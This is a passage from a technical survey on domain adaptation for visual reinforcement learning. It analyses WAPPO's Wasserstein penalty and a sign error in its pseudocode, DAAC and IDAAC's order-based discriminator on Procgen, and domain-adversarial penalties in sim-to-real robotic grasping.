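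It is less certain that the gains come from the Wasserstein distance itself. In *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) found that the critic's loss is a poor estimate of the distance, and that more accurate estimates produced worse images. A good estimate would need impractically large batches. On ordinary batches, the computed distance to the data was even smaller for a set of cluster centres than for real samples. They attribute the method's success to the limit on the critic's slope, which also helps GANs that use other losses. Part of their argument concerns Euclidean distances between pixels and does not carry over directly to learned features. But if the slope limit also explains the results here, a gradient-reversal discriminator with a similar limit might work just as well.

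*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states that the Wasserstein distance solves the saturation problem but does not guarantee an accurate critic or prevent mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few kinds of output.

### Wasserstein Adversarial PPO

*Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation* (Shen, Qu and colleagues, 2017) used a Wasserstein critic to align a classifier's features between labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples. A gradient penalty controlled the critic's slope. On text and image datasets, the method outperformed earlier ways of learning features that are the same in both domains.

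Roy and Konidaris brought the idea to reinforcement learning with Wasserstein Adversarial Proximal Policy Optimization, or WAPPO. The agent minimises

L_WAPPO = L_PPO + λ L_Conf

where L_PPO is the ordinary loss of the PPO algorithm and L_Conf is the Wasserstein critic's estimate of the distance between source and target features. The policy and value networks share a convolutional encoder, and L_Conf affects only this encoder. The Wasserstein critic is a separate stack of fully connected layers, each 512 units wide.

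The agent's buffer holds 5,000 unpaired target images without rewards. Each training round updates the Wasserstein critic five times on random batches from both domains, then updates the agent once. The agent's update uses source observations, actions and rewards for the PPO loss, and observations from both domains for the penalty. The critic is not needed after training, so the penalty adds no computation when the agent acts.

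Roy and Konidaris stress one difference from a GAN. Real images stay fixed while the generator's output moves towards them, but here one encoder produces both sets of features, and both change whenever its weights change. The gradient of the distance therefore has two terms:

∇W = E_S[∇f(z)] − E_T[∇f(z)]

The two-sided loss has one term for the source features and one for the target features, whereas a GAN needs only the second. This loss was presented as novel, although Shen and colleagues' classifier had already used it. It lets the encoder bring the domains together anywhere in feature space, but the penalty can then change the source features on which the policy depends, so the PPO loss has to keep those features useful for control.

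Roy and Konidaris chose weight clipping over a gradient penalty to test the effect of the new loss on its own, and suggested combining the loss with a gradient penalty in future work.

### A sign error in the printed algorithm

Readers who implement WAPPO from its published pseudocode will train the encoder in the wrong direction. Let S be the critic's average score for a batch of source features and T its average score for a batch of target features. The paper defines the distance as S − T, and the pseudocode correctly trains the critic to increase this difference. The agent should then decrease it. But the printed update performs gradient descent on

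−S + T + L_PPO

which increases S − T and drives the domains apart. With μ as the learning rate and θ as the weights of the agent's network, the correct update is

θ ← θ − μ ∇_θ [ L_PPO + λ(S − T) ]

Suppose each feature is a single number and the critic's score is the feature itself. If all source features are at 2 and all target features are at 0, the distance is 2. If we ignore the PPO loss and use λ = 1 and a step size of 0.1, the correct update moves the source features to 1.9 and the target features to 0.1, which reduces the distance to 1.8. The printed update moves them to 2.1 and −0.1, which increases the distance to 2.2.

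The error appears in both the 2020 preprint and the 2021 published version. The printed algorithm also omits λ and the clipping step. Shen and colleagues' pseudocode has the correct sign. Roy and Konidaris's results suggest that their code did too, since an encoder that pushed the two domains' features apart would be unlikely to produce the aligned features and high target rewards they report.

### Cartpole and the altered Procgen games

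Roy and Konidaris tested WAPPO on Visual Cartpole, in which the colours of the cart, pole, track and background differ between domains, and on all 16 Procgen games. To make the domains of a game differ only in appearance, they gave each one a fixed set of colours and character images. Restarting a maze game still produces a new maze with a new starting point and goal, but in the same visual style. Each domain therefore contains many layouts in one style, so the agent can hide the domain without hiding the layout.

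Each trial had one source domain and one target domain. There were five trials for Cartpole and for each easy game, and three for each hard game. The experiments compared WAPPO with three baselines:

- PPO without any method for transfer.
- PPO with the feature-matching loss from Robust Domain Randomization, which penalises the Euclidean distance between features from different domains.
- VR Goggles, which trains an image-translation network to redraw target images in the source domain's style, then passes them to a PPO agent trained in the source domain.

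On Cartpole, WAPPO scored far higher in the target domain than PPO or feature matching, but VR Goggles scored higher still. Roy and Konidaris say this is because the background colour is the only distraction and the cart and pole fill most of the image. The size of the cart and pole is a plausible reason, because image translation tends to neglect small objects. But the claim about the background does not fit their own description of the task, in which the colours of the cart, pole and track also change.

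WAPPO had the highest target-domain score in 14 of the 16 easy Procgen games. It tied with PPO in Chaser and with feature matching in Coinrun. In both games, every method scored about as well in the target domain as in the source, so there was little to gain from a transfer method. On the hard versions, WAPPO led in 12 games and tied with PPO in Plunder, Chaser and Leaper. In Maze, it did worse than PPO but better than the other two transfer methods. The visual style of Maze changes little between domains, which leaves little for the penalty to correct.

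WAPPO also tended to score higher in the source domain. Roy and Konidaris suggest that alignment helped the agent ignore distracting details there too. If so, some of the improvement in target scores came from learning the game better rather than from losing less in transfer, and the number of games won combines the two effects.

### How strong is the comparison?

These experiments measure adaptation to a known target, not generalisation to an unknown one. Li and colleagues point out this difference when they introduce DARL. Roy and Konidaris list transfer to unseen domains as future work, along with physical robots and problems outside the block MDP.

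The feature-matching baseline also had to work outside its intended setting. Robust Domain Randomization trains on many source domains and then meets a new one, but here it had a single source and images from the target. The images were not paired either, and Roy and Konidaris themselves explain that without pairs its loss pulls together observations of different hidden states. A short calculation shows how damaging this can be. For independently drawn source features a and target features b, the average squared distance is

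E‖a − b‖² = ‖mean(a) − mean(b)‖² + spread(a) + spread(b)

where spread is the total variance of the features. Minimising this quantity brings the two averages together, but it also squeezes each domain's features towards a single point, where the policy could no longer distinguish one state from another. The Wasserstein distance is zero whenever the two distributions are the same, however widely they spread. WAPPO's victory over this baseline therefore shows an advantage over an unsuitable loss, not over the best use of Robust Domain Randomization.

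Gradient reversal with the same buffer of target images would have been a more informative baseline, but no agent used it, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the Wasserstein distance rather than from adversarial alignment in general. Roy and Konidaris did not tune hyperparameters for any method, which avoids favouring WAPPO but may leave some baselines below their best. Each hard game had three trials, each with a single pair of visual styles, so an unusually easy or difficult pair could also change which method wins.

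As evidence that the features were aligned, Roy and Konidaris plotted the Cartpole features along the two directions in which they varied most, found by principal component analysis. WAPPO's source and target features covered similar regions, while the target features of PPO and feature matching occupied a small part of the region covered by their source features. But the plot would omit a difference between domains that lies along a direction with little overall variation, and a probe trained on all the dimensions could still use that difference to identify the domain. The Wasserstein penalty is particularly prone to leaving such a difference, since a small but consistent offset adds very little to the penalty.

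Changing the distance does not solve the problem of marginal alignment either, since an encoder that swaps left-leaning and right-leaning poles between domains can still reach a Wasserstein distance of zero. The distance also does not distinguish differences in appearance from differences in behaviour. In the earlier Ninja example, a feature that records whether a bomb lies ahead equals 1 in 75% of steps in one level and 25% in the other. Half of the probability has to move between 0 and 1, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.5, even though the feature describes only the task. The encoder could shrink this distance by moving the two values closer together, which would make the bomb harder for the policy to detect.

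A Wasserstein critic with one output can compare only two domains, so comparing every pair among 200 Procgen levels would require estimating 19,900 distances. Comparing each level with the mixture of all levels would require only 200.

### Later tests and successors

An independent comparison in *P3O* (You, Peng and colleagues, 2023) found much less consistent transfer. It tested WAPPO on CarRacing, a driving game, with one source environment and six visually different targets. WAPPO scored 685 in the source. Its scores in the targets included 711, 615 and 426, but it failed completely in the sixth, scoring −19. Training was also slow, taking between 2.1 and 2.6 million steps to converge in five of the targets, and it did not converge in the sixth.

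The method of You et al. scored above 850 in every target, but it learns from expert demonstrations and rewards there, and WAPPO has neither. LUSR is a closer comparison. It uses an autoencoder to extract features that the domains share, then reuses a policy trained in the source. LUSR clearly beat WAPPO in the first, third and fourth targets, by 791 to 426 in the third. But WAPPO scored 580 in the fifth, where LUSR scored −59, and both failed in the sixth, so neither was reliably better. The table also lists two different source scores for PPO, 433 for the baseline and 816 for the pre-trained policy, so modest differences between methods deserve little weight.

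In *RePo*, Zhu, Gadipudi and colleagues (2023) questioned whether the two distributions should match at all. An agent gathers its data by exploring, so it may reach some states more often in one domain than in the other even when the encoder is perfect. Their method adapts a trained agent's image encoder to a new environment without rewards, while the rest of the agent stays fixed. It matches only the supports of the two distributions, which are the sets of feature values that can occur, by reweighting the training features before comparing them with the new ones. In the Ninja example, suitable weights would turn the 75% into 25%, and the bomb feature would no longer count as a difference between the domains.

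Park and Lee (2026), in *Domain Adaptation with Adaptive Imagination for Visual Reinforcement Learning*, argue that matching one state at a time is ill-posed, because an encoder can map a target image to a plausible but wrong source state and the discriminator cannot detect the mistake. A sequence of states can reveal it. For example, if a cartpole encoder confused left with right in only some positions, the pole would appear to jump from one side to the other between frames. Park and Lee's discriminator therefore compares whole trajectories of states and actions, using the standard classification loss rather than a Wasserstein distance. When target data are scarce, they also use a learned dynamics model to generate more trajectories, and cut each one off when a second discriminator no longer classifies it as similar to the target data. Their method outperformed the other adaptation methods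 they tested across seven simulated control tasks.

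## Why hide how far an episode has progressed?

Gradient reversal and the Wasserstein penalty both require a label for the domain each observation came from, and hiding which Procgen level an observation came from can also hide the level's layout. Raileanu and Fergus instead train a discriminator to predict which of two observations from the same episode came first, given their features. They chose this label because, in their explanation, agents memorise levels because predicting future reward requires facts about a level that choosing an action does not.

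### The policy–value asymmetry

The short black level and the long blue level of Ninja illustrate the argument. Both begin with the same arrangement of platform and bombs, and in both the agent should move right, because the goal always lies in that direction. A trained PPO agent finishes the short level in 24 steps and the long one in 50. Reaching the goal pays 10, nothing else pays anything, and the discount factor is 0.999, so the values of the two opening states are

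V(short) = 10 × 0.999²⁴ ≈ 9.76

V(long) = 10 × 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 9.51

The agent sees only part of the level at a time, so the opening image does not show how far away the goal is. The policy does not need that distance, but an accurate value prediction does, and the background colour is the only clue to it. A value network that ignored the colour could at best predict about 9.64 for both openings, an error of 0.13 each time. Encoding the colour removes this error. But if the policy network shares the encoder, it also receives the colour and may base its actions on it, even though the colour has no meaning in a new level. Raileanu and Fergus call this the policy–value asymmetry.

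Features that predict value can also omit information the policy needs. Garcin and colleagues describe an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line, accepting good ones and rejecting defective ones. For an agent that always decides correctly, the value of a state depends on how many parts remain, not on whether the current part is defective. The smallest set of features that predicts value perfectly therefore omits whether the part is defective, which is the only information the policy needs. If a shared encoder has limited capacity, features for predicting value can crowd out features for choosing actions.

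Raileanu and Fergus found signs that real agents had memorised level lengths. In Ninja, CoinRun, Climber and Jumper, PPO agents trained on 200 levels predicted values that rose almost linearly during an episode, although single images do not show how many steps remain. Agents trained on 10,000 levels showed no such trend and generalised better.

They also trained PPO agents on six training sets of between 200 and 10,000 levels, and found that in most games the agents with larger value errors scored higher on test levels. This is weaker evidence, because extra levels both make values harder to memorise and give the policy more varied training data. Value error and test score could therefore rise together even if accurate value predictions did not harm the policy.

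### Separate networks and an advantage head

Decoupled Advantage Actor-Critic (DAAC) gives the policy and value networks separate encoders. The value network's gradient never reaches the policy's encoder, so the value network can memorise levels without passing that information to the policy.

Raileanu and Fergus thought that separation alone would fail. Earlier experiments with phasic policy gradient (PPG), another algorithm with two networks, had suggested that a policy network learns poorly without the gradient from value prediction. DAAC replaces that gradient with one from predicting the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state:

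A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on.

For an ideal agent in Ninja, moving right has an advantage of zero in both levels. Standing still for one step delays the reward by a step, so its advantage is −0.0098 in the short level and −0.0095 in the long one. This difference in advantage is about a thousandth of the difference in value between the levels. Length can affect the advantage more. If running into a bomb ends the episode without a reward, that action loses the whole value of the state, so its advantage is −9.76 in the short level and −9.51 in the long one. Even then, the difference between levels is small compared with the difference between a safe action and a fatal one.

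Each round of training begins with the current policy playing 64 copies of the game for 256 steps each. The value network's predictions then provide estimated advantages. At every step, the agent compares what it predicted with what happened:

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

The estimate Â_t adds this step's δ to those of later steps, shrinking each successive term by a factor of 0.999 × 0.95. The policy network makes one pass over the batch to maximise

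J_DAAC = J_PPO + 0.01 × entropy − 0.25 × (squared error of the predicted advantages)

where J_PPO is PPO's clipped policy objective and the entropy term rewards randomness in the actions. The value network makes nine passes over the same batch to predict the discounted rewards that followed each observation.

Two ablations with five seeds each tested the design. In one, the policy network kept its separate encoder but predicted the value instead of the advantage. In the other, a single network chose the actions and predicted both the value and the advantage. DAAC outperformed both variants in most Procgen games, on training and test levels, and roughly matched them in CaveFlyer and Maze. The results support keeping value prediction out of the policy's encoder, as the theory implies.

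Later results on the advantage head are mixed. Garcin and colleagues found that separating PPO's networks, without replacing the value gradient, raised both training and test scores on Procgen. The separated networks outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters. Adding advantage prediction to the policy network had no noticeable effect, except when they also trained the value network with MICo, which arranges features according to differences in value. MICo alone lowered the scores, but adding advantage prediction raised them sharply.

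Value information in the policy's features does not necessarily harm generalisation. PPG trains the policy's encoder to predict value in occasional extra phases, yet it generalises better than PPO. Garcin and colleagues attribute this to the large and varied batches used in those phases, which favour patterns of value that hold across levels. They also found less level information in the features of a separate policy network than in those of a shared one, as expected from the asymmetry.

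Moon, Lee and Song (2022), in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, questioned whether the policy and value networks need to be separate. They measured how much a training step that improves the value prediction for one state also improves predictions for others. This effect weakened as the number of training levels grew, which suggests that the value network was memorising states one by one. Their algorithm, delayed-critic policy gradient (DCPG), keeps a shared encoder but trains the value network less often and on more data. With PPO's average scaled to 100, DCPG scored 184.5 on test levels, against 160.3 for PPG and 136.7 for their own run of DAAC. A shared encoder can therefore generalise well if the value network is trained to discourage memorisation.

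### Which observation came first?

Even a separate policy encoder can pick up facts about the training levels. To discourage this, Invariant Decoupled Advantage Actor-Critic (IDAAC) adds a domain-confusion penalty to DAAC's policy network. Raileanu and Fergus reason that features which identify the number of remaining steps are specific to a level. They argue that such features also reveal the order of observations in an episode, because the number falls with every step, so hiding the order should also hide the number of remaining steps.

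The discriminator D takes the features of two observations from one trajectory, s_i and s_j, and outputs the probability that s_i came first. The encoder E has a separate loss:

L_E = −½ log D(E(s_i), E(s_j)) − ½ log [ 1 − D(E(s_i), E(s_j)) ]

IDAAC maximises J_DAAC − λL_E, where L_E is Tzeng and colleagues' confusion loss applied to the order of observations instead of their domain. The value network has no penalty, so it can keep whatever information about progress it needs.

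Order is a convenient label because it requires no list of levels and gives the discriminator two equally likely answers however many levels there are. A batch also contains many pairs from the same episode, so examples do not run short as they can with 200 level labels.

The discriminator's loss in the paper, however, contains a mistake:

L_D = −log D(E(s_i), E(s_j)) − log [ 1 − D(E(s_i), E(s_j)) ]

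Both terms use the same pair in the same order. If D outputs p for that pair, the loss is −log p − log(1 − p), whichever observation came first. This loss is lowest, at 1.39, when p = 0.5, and rises to 2.41 at p = 0.9. A discriminator trained on this formula would therefore learn to output one half for every pair. The formula is twice the encoder's loss, so both networks would minimize the same quantity and the training would not be adversarial. Once D's output no longer depended on its inputs, the penalty would give the encoder no gradient, and IDAAC would reduce to DAAC.

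A working loss reverses the pair in the second term. If s_i is the earlier observation, it is

L_D = −log D(E(s_i), E(s_j)) − log [ 1 − D(E(s_j), E(s_i)) ]

A discriminator that outputs 0.9 for the correct order and 0.1 for the reverse now has a loss of 0.21, while one that always outputs 0.5 still has a loss of 1.39. The encoder's loss needs no change. The paper's pseudocode repeats the mistake, and anyone who implements it as printed may not notice it, because IDAAC and DAAC have very similar scores.

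### How much did the penalty add?

Raileanu and Fergus express each game's score as a percentage of PPO's and average across games, so PPO scores 100. On Procgen's standard easy setting, with ten seeds, DAAC scored 162.3 ± 6.2 on test levels and IDAAC scored 163.7 ± 6.1, where ± gives the standard deviation across seeds. DAAC's design therefore improved on PPO by about 62 points, and the order penalty added 1.4. The standard error of that 1.4-point difference is about 2.8 points, so the overall scores are compatible with a small benefit, no benefit or slight harm from the penalty. Scores on training levels were also close, at 131.0 for DAAC and 132.2 for IDAAC.

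Individual games varied more. The test scores below are averages with standard deviations.

| Game | DAAC, no penalty | IDAAC, with penalty | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plunder | 20.7 ± 3.3 | 23.3 ± 1.4 | +2.6 |
| Miner | 8.6 ± 0.9 | 9.5 ± 0.4 | +0.9 |
| BigFish | 17.8 ± 1.4 | 18.5 ± 1.2 | +0.7 |
| Climber | 7.8 ± 0.2 | 8.3 ± 0.4 | +0.5 |
| Maze | 5.5 ± 0.2 | 5.6 ± 0.3 | +0.1 |
| Ninja | 6.8 ± 0.4 | 6.8 ± 0.4 | 0 |
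| Dodgeball | 3.3 ± 0.5 | 3.2 ± 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Jumper | 6.5 ± 0.4 | 6.3 ± 0.2 | −0.2 |
| FruitBot | 28.6 ± 0.6 | 27.9 ± 0.5 | −0.7 |

The score rose in 12 of the 16 games, fell in three and stayed the same in Ninja. If the penalty made no difference, a split at least this uneven among the 15 games whose scores changed would occur only about 3.5% of the time. This is some evidence of a small, widespread benefit. But the improvements do not follow the theory closely. Raileanu and Fergus illustrated the memorised level lengths with Ninja, CoinRun, Climber and Jumper, and the penalty raised the score in only two of those four.

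The scores for individual games also do not match the overall scores. Dividing each game's score by PPO's and averaging gives about 169 for DAAC and 176 for IDAAC, a difference of 7 points, whereas the overall scores differ by 1.4. Rounding is far too small to explain this, and the same calculation for PPG gives 150, close to its reported 152.2. If the 7-point difference is right, Plunder alone accounts for more than two fifths of the penalty's benefit.

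Plunder is also the game where DAAC was hardest to reproduce. When Moon and colleagues ran DAAC with the same settings for every game, it scored 5.6 ± 0.6 in Plunder instead of the reported 20.7, although the two papers' PPO scores were almost the same. In Miner, it scored 4.4 instead of 8.6. DAAC's overall score fell from the reported 162.3 to 136.7 ± 7.6. Moon and colleagues say that the original results used different settings for each game, but Raileanu and Fergus write in their appendix that they used the same settings for all games. The instructions released with Raileanu and Fergus's code include both a shared default and settings tuned for each game, so they don't show which produced the reported results. Moon and colleagues did not run IDAAC, but the unexplained drop in DAAC's score is many times larger than the penalty's reported effect.

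The best penalty weight also suggests that the penalty had a weak effect. Raileanu and Fergus tried six values between 0.001 and 0.2, and the smallest worked best on Procgen. At that weight, moving the discriminator from 99% confidence to complete uncertainty improves the policy's objective by only 0.0016, while the entropy bonus can contribute up to 0.027 with Procgen's 15 actions. These are the sizes of the terms, not of their gradients, but they make it doubtful that the penalty removed all information about order. Raileanu and Fergus report no discriminator accuracy that would show whether it did.

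They ran the same search on three control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with a different background video in each episode, and there a weight of 0.1 worked best. One possible reason for the hundredfold difference is that a background video changes over time. If the encoder memorises the training videos, it can tell early frames from late ones, and hiding their order then removes a distraction that the agent should ignore. On held-out videos, DAAC and IDAAC both beat PPO, PPG and UCB-DrAC, a method based on altered copies of the images. DAAC did so without the penalty, so these results are not evidence that the penalty helps.

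A smaller generalisation gap does not necessarily show a benefit either. In Maze, PPO scored 9.1 on training levels and 5.5 on test levels, a gap of 3.6. DAAC reduced the gap to 1.1 and IDAAC to 0.8, but almost entirely because their training scores were lower, at 6.6 and 6.4. Test scores barely changed. Kirk and colleagues warn against judging agents by the gap alone.

### What hiding order leaves behind

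If IDAAC's encoder hides order completely, its features cannot record the number of remaining steps, because that number would reveal the order of every pair of observations. Raileanu and Fergus make the stronger claim that the features cannot carry any information about the number of remaining steps, which does not follow.

The order penalty leaves in place the association between colour and value that motivated it. Suppose the background colour stays the same throughout an episode, and the encoder outputs only whether it is black or blue. Two observations from the same episode then have identical features, so no discriminator can tell which came first, and the penalty is as low as it can be. Yet the features identify the level perfectly. They also carry information about the remaining steps, because a black background means that there are at most 24.

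A changing feature can escape as well. For a given encoder, the best possible discriminator is

D*(f, g) = p(f, g) / ( p(f, g) + p(g, f) )

where p(f, g) is how often the earlier observation has features f and the later one has features g. The output is always one half if every pair of features is equally common in both orders. Consider a feature that records how far an observation is from the middle of a 24-step episode. Steps 4 and 20 both give a value of 8. Playing the episode backwards leaves this feature unchanged, so it reveals nothing about order, but a value of 8 narrows the number of remaining steps to 20 or 4.

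Raileanu and Fergus note that a Procgen background can vary slightly within a level, and the penalty can act on any variation that indicates how far the agent has come. A constant colour can also matter when combined with another feature. Suppose one wall pattern appears late in the black level and early in the blue one. Neither colour nor pattern reveals order alone, but the two together do. The encoder can then lower the penalty by dropping either the colour or the pattern, and nothing in the penalty favours one over the other.

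Their own test with altered backgrounds cannot show how much of this information remains in the features. They took 1,000 observations from 20 training levels, made ten copies of each with different backgrounds, and measured how far the policy network's features moved. DAAC's and IDAAC's features moved less than those of PPO and PPG in Ninja, Jumper and Climber. DAAC has no order penalty, so the penalty cannot be the main reason for this shared advantage. A classifier could also still detect the background even if the features moved only a little. The resulting action probabilities did not differ significantly between methods, but this result is hard to interpret because several Procgen actions have the same effect.

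The penalty can also remove information that the policy needs. Suppose an agent must fetch a key and then walk to a locked door, so where it should go next depends on whether it has the key. If it picks up the key halfway through the episode, then half of all randomly chosen pairs of observations include one from before the pickup and one from after. A discriminator given only whether the agent has the key can order all of those pairs correctly and half of the others, for an accuracy of 75%. To reduce that accuracy to chance, the encoder would have to hide whether the agent has the key.

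Heist, a Procgen game with keys and locks, may show this effect. The penalty lowered the average training score from 5.2 to 4.5, while the test score rose from 3.3 to 3.5. Cartpole Swingup, one of the control tasks, is another likely case. The pole starts out hanging down and the agent has to swing it upright, so the pole's angle reveals which of two observations is earlier. No policy can control the pole without knowing that angle. A strong enough penalty would remove it from the features and make the task impossible, so the penalty's weight has to be low enough to leave some information about order.

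Raileanu and Fergus acknowledge that hiding progress will not help with every problem, and expect it to help most where the agent sees only part of its surroundings, has a goal to reach, and plays episodes of varying length. In a talk on the paper, they described the aim as learning features that are invariant to the episode step. This is more accurate than calling the features invariant to the level, as the paper does, because features can be independent of the step and still identify the level.

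### The video discriminator that inspired it

Raileanu and Fergus cite a video method as similar, but it removes a different kind of information. In *Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations from Video*, Denton and Birodkar (2017) trained two encoders. One produces content features, which should stay constant during a clip, and the other produces pose features, which should describe what changes. A third network is trained to reconstruct a later frame from the content features of an earlier frame and the pose features of the later one.

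Their discriminator takes two sets of pose features and predicts whether they came from the same clip. It trains on both kinds of pair. The pose encoder is then trained to bring the discriminator's output to one half on pairs from the same clip. Anything that stays constant within a clip but differs between clips, such as an object's identity, helps the discriminator, so the encoder must remove it. If each clip were an episode from a different level, this discriminator would immediately detect each level's constant background colour.

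The two discriminators therefore respond to different features. The comparison below assumes that the agent picks up the key equally far into every level.

| Feature | Does it help tell levels apart? | Does it help tell which observation came first? |
|---|---|---|
| Background colour that is constant in each level | Yes | No |
| Whether the agent has the key | No | Yes |
| Number of remaining steps, in levels of different lengths | Partly | Yes |
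| A bomb ahead, equally likely at any step in any level | No | No |

Denton and Birodkar also found that such a penalty can remove too much. In videos of two bouncing handwritten digits, the pose features kept too little information about content for the model to match each position to the right digit, so the researchers had to give the digits different colours. Their method assumes that no pose is distinctive of a particular clip.

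Removing content from the pose features does limited damage in their model, because the content encoder keeps it and the reconstruction network receives both sets of features. IDAAC's value network also keeps information that the penalty removes from the policy, but the policy cannot use that information when choosing actions.

### Other routes to the same goal

Moon and colleagues obtained a much larger improvement by training the encoder to help a discriminator instead of fooling it. They added a discriminator to DCPG that judges whether a state, an action and a next state really occurred together. The false examples contain either a wrong next state or a wrong action. To help the discriminator, the encoder has to preserve in its features how the game changes from one step to the next. The test score rose from 184.5 to 202.2, with ten seeds. This shows that features with more information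 about time can generalise better. It does not directly contradict IDAAC, since knowing what one action does is different from knowing how far an episode has progressed.

Hiding order also does little for games in which the agent must work out a route. In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) point out that IDAAC and other methods that try to make agents ignore certain properties, such as the order of observations, had brought little improvement in Maze and Heist. Their alternative, ExpGen, trains several agents to earn rewards and another to visit as many different states as possible. At test time, it follows the reward-seeking agents when they agree on an action and explores when they do not. With 200 training levels, ExpGen solved 74% of new Heist levels and 83% of new mazes, compared with 66% of mazes for the best earlier method. Combining ExpGen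 with IDAAC set a new record across the whole Procgen suite.

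## Do these penalties help robots trained in simulation?

A simulator lets a robot practise millions of times without wear or damage, but its images and physics differ from the real world's. A domain-confusion penalty acts on features computed from images, so it can help more with the difference in images than with the difference in physics. Robot experiments suggest that the penalty can reduce the number of labelled real examples a robot needs. However, few of these experiments isolate the penalty's effect, and most of the recent ones train robots by imitation rather than reinforcement learning.

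### Differences in images and in physics

Simulators draw scenes with simplified textures, lighting and camera noise, so the same arrangement of arm and objects looks different in simulation than it does through a real camera. This resembles the block MDP, with one emission function in the simulator and another in the real world. Physics errors are a separate problem, because if the simulator has the wrong mass or friction, the same command moves an object a different distance and the two domains no longer share their dynamics.

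Domain randomisation changes the simulator rather than the encoder's loss. Díez and Aznar (2026) explain in *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* that a policy able to cope with enough variation in lighting, textures and object positions may also cope with the real world, without any real training data. Park and Lee object that engineers choose by hand what to vary, and the real world may differ in some way they did not foresee. But randomisation can also vary masses and friction, so it can directly address errors in the simulated physics.

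Image translation uses a GAN to redraw simulated images in the style of real ones before the robot trains on them. (VR Goggles instead redraws real images in the style of simulated ones.) A person can inspect the redrawn images, but a GAN trained only for realism may move or erase an obstacle. Pairing trains the encoder to give the same features to a simulated and a real image of the same scene. This prevents the encoder from matching a pole leaning left with one leaning right, but someone has to find or create the pairs.

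A feature discriminator needs only unlabelled real images, without an image generator or pairs of simulated and real images, but it doesn't guarantee that matching features represent matching scenes. Díez and Aznar avoided adversarial training because it is unstable. They used two autoencoders, one for simulated images and one for real images, with a shared decoder to encourage common features. With 45,225 simulated and 4,556 real images, their indoor navigation classifier reached almost 91% accuracy on real images.

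### A large test on robotic grasping

*Using Simulation and Domain Adaptation to Improve Efficiency of Deep Robotic Grasping* (Bousmalis, Irpan and colleagues, 2017) compared several of these approaches in more than 25,000 physical grasps. The network takes camera images and a proposed arm motion as input and predicts the probability that the grasp will succeed. A hand-written controller uses these predictions to choose motions. The network learns from recorded successes and failures by supervised learning, not by imitating an expert or using one of the reinforcement learning algorithms described earlier.

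The training data included up to 9.4 million labelled real images and about 8 million simulated ones, which showed randomly generated shapes. Gradient reversal acted on the network's last convolutional layer. The table gives the percentage of successful grasps on 36 unfamiliar objects, and each percentage is based on 612 attempts.

| Training method | 9.4 million real images | 1.9 million | 940,000 | 188,000 | 94,000 |
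|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 67.7 | 64.9 | 62.8 | 35.5 | 31.1 |
| Real and simulated images | 73.6 | 69.6 | 65.2 | 58.4 | 39.9 |
| Separate normalisation, randomisation | 75.6 | 70.2 | 73.3 | 63.6 | 51.0 |
| Separate normalisation, penalty | 76.3 | 68.1 | 71.9 | 61.9 | 59.3 |
| Separate normalisation, randomisation, penalty | 72.6 | 66.5 | 74.9 | 63.7 | 43.8 |
| Separate normalisation, image translation, penalty | 76.7 | 74.1 | 70.7 | 68.5 | 60.0 |

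Much of the improvement comes from adding simulated images to the training data, which raised success by 23 percentage points when there were 188,000 real images. The version with the penalty usually did better still, but it also normalised the two domains separately, so its gain over plain mixing combines the effects of both changes. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's outputs using averages over a batch, and using separate averages for simulated and real images removes some of the difference between them even without the penalty.

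The penalty is the only difference in just one comparison, the one on randomised images. Adding it there reduced success in three of the five cases, and by 2.4 points on average across all five. Only the 7.2-point drop with 94,000 real images clearly exceeds what chance would produce in 612 grasps. Used separately, randomisation and the penalty gave results within about two points of each other, except with 94,000 real images, where the penalty did eight points better. These results do not show that either method is clearly better, and they give no reason to expect the two to work better together.

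The last row shows GraspGAN, which combines the penalty with image translation. To stop the generator from moving objects, Bousmalis and colleagues also trained it to predict which pixels belonged to the arm, the tray and the objects. Adding translation to the penalty raised success by an average of 2.5 points, and by about six points in two of the five cases. GraspGAN with 188,000 labelled real images slightly outperformed a network trained on all 9.4 million real images and no simulation, so the paper claims a 50-fold reduction in real data.

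Image translation had a much larger effect when the grasping network had no labelled real images for training. Success was 24% with ordinary simulated images, 36% with randomised ones and 63% with translated ones. The last figure is about the same as with 940,000 labelled real images. That network trained only on translated images, so the improvement came from translation, not from the feature penalty. Real labels may still have influenced the result, because Bousmalis and colleagues chose their models by accuracy on 94,000 labelled real samples and do not mention an exception for this test.

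*Multi-Task Domain Adaptation for Deep Learning of Instance Grasping from Simulation* (Fang, Bai and colleagues, 2017) applied a domain-adversarial loss to a more specific task, picking a chosen object out of clutter. The real data came from robots that had grasped objects indiscriminately, so training the network did not require real robots to pick out chosen objects. *Attribute-Based Robotic Grasping with Data-Efficient Adaptation* (2025) uses the same basic design, adapting an image encoder with a domain classifier and unlabelled images from the new domain.

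### How much can a few real labels or pairs add?

Two other early studies better show how the penalty compares with real labels. *Adapting Deep Visuomotor Representations with Weak Pairwise Constraints* (Tzeng, Devin and colleagues, 2015) combined a confusion loss with pairs of simulated and real images. In the first test, a network estimated the position of a robot's gripper from a picture. After training on 1,005 simulated images, its average error on real images was 25.4 cm. The confusion loss reduced the error to 6.7 cm without real labels, but training on just five labelled real images, with no simulation, gave 4.4 cm.

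Pairing those five images with simulated images of the same poses gave an error of 5.2 cm, and adding the confusion loss gave 4.0 cm. This 1.2 cm difference is smaller than the 2.5 cm variation reported for pairing alone over three runs. The confusion loss may have made training more reliable, since the combined method varied by only 0.02 cm.

In the second test, the robot had to place a loop of rope over a hook. None of the real images had labels, so Tzeng and colleagues used features from an early layer to match each of 100 real images with the most similar of 4,000 simulated ones. They then used the hook position in the simulated image as an approximate label for the real one. The robot succeeded in 76% of attempts with features trained on these pairs and labels, compared with 38% with features trained only in simulation.

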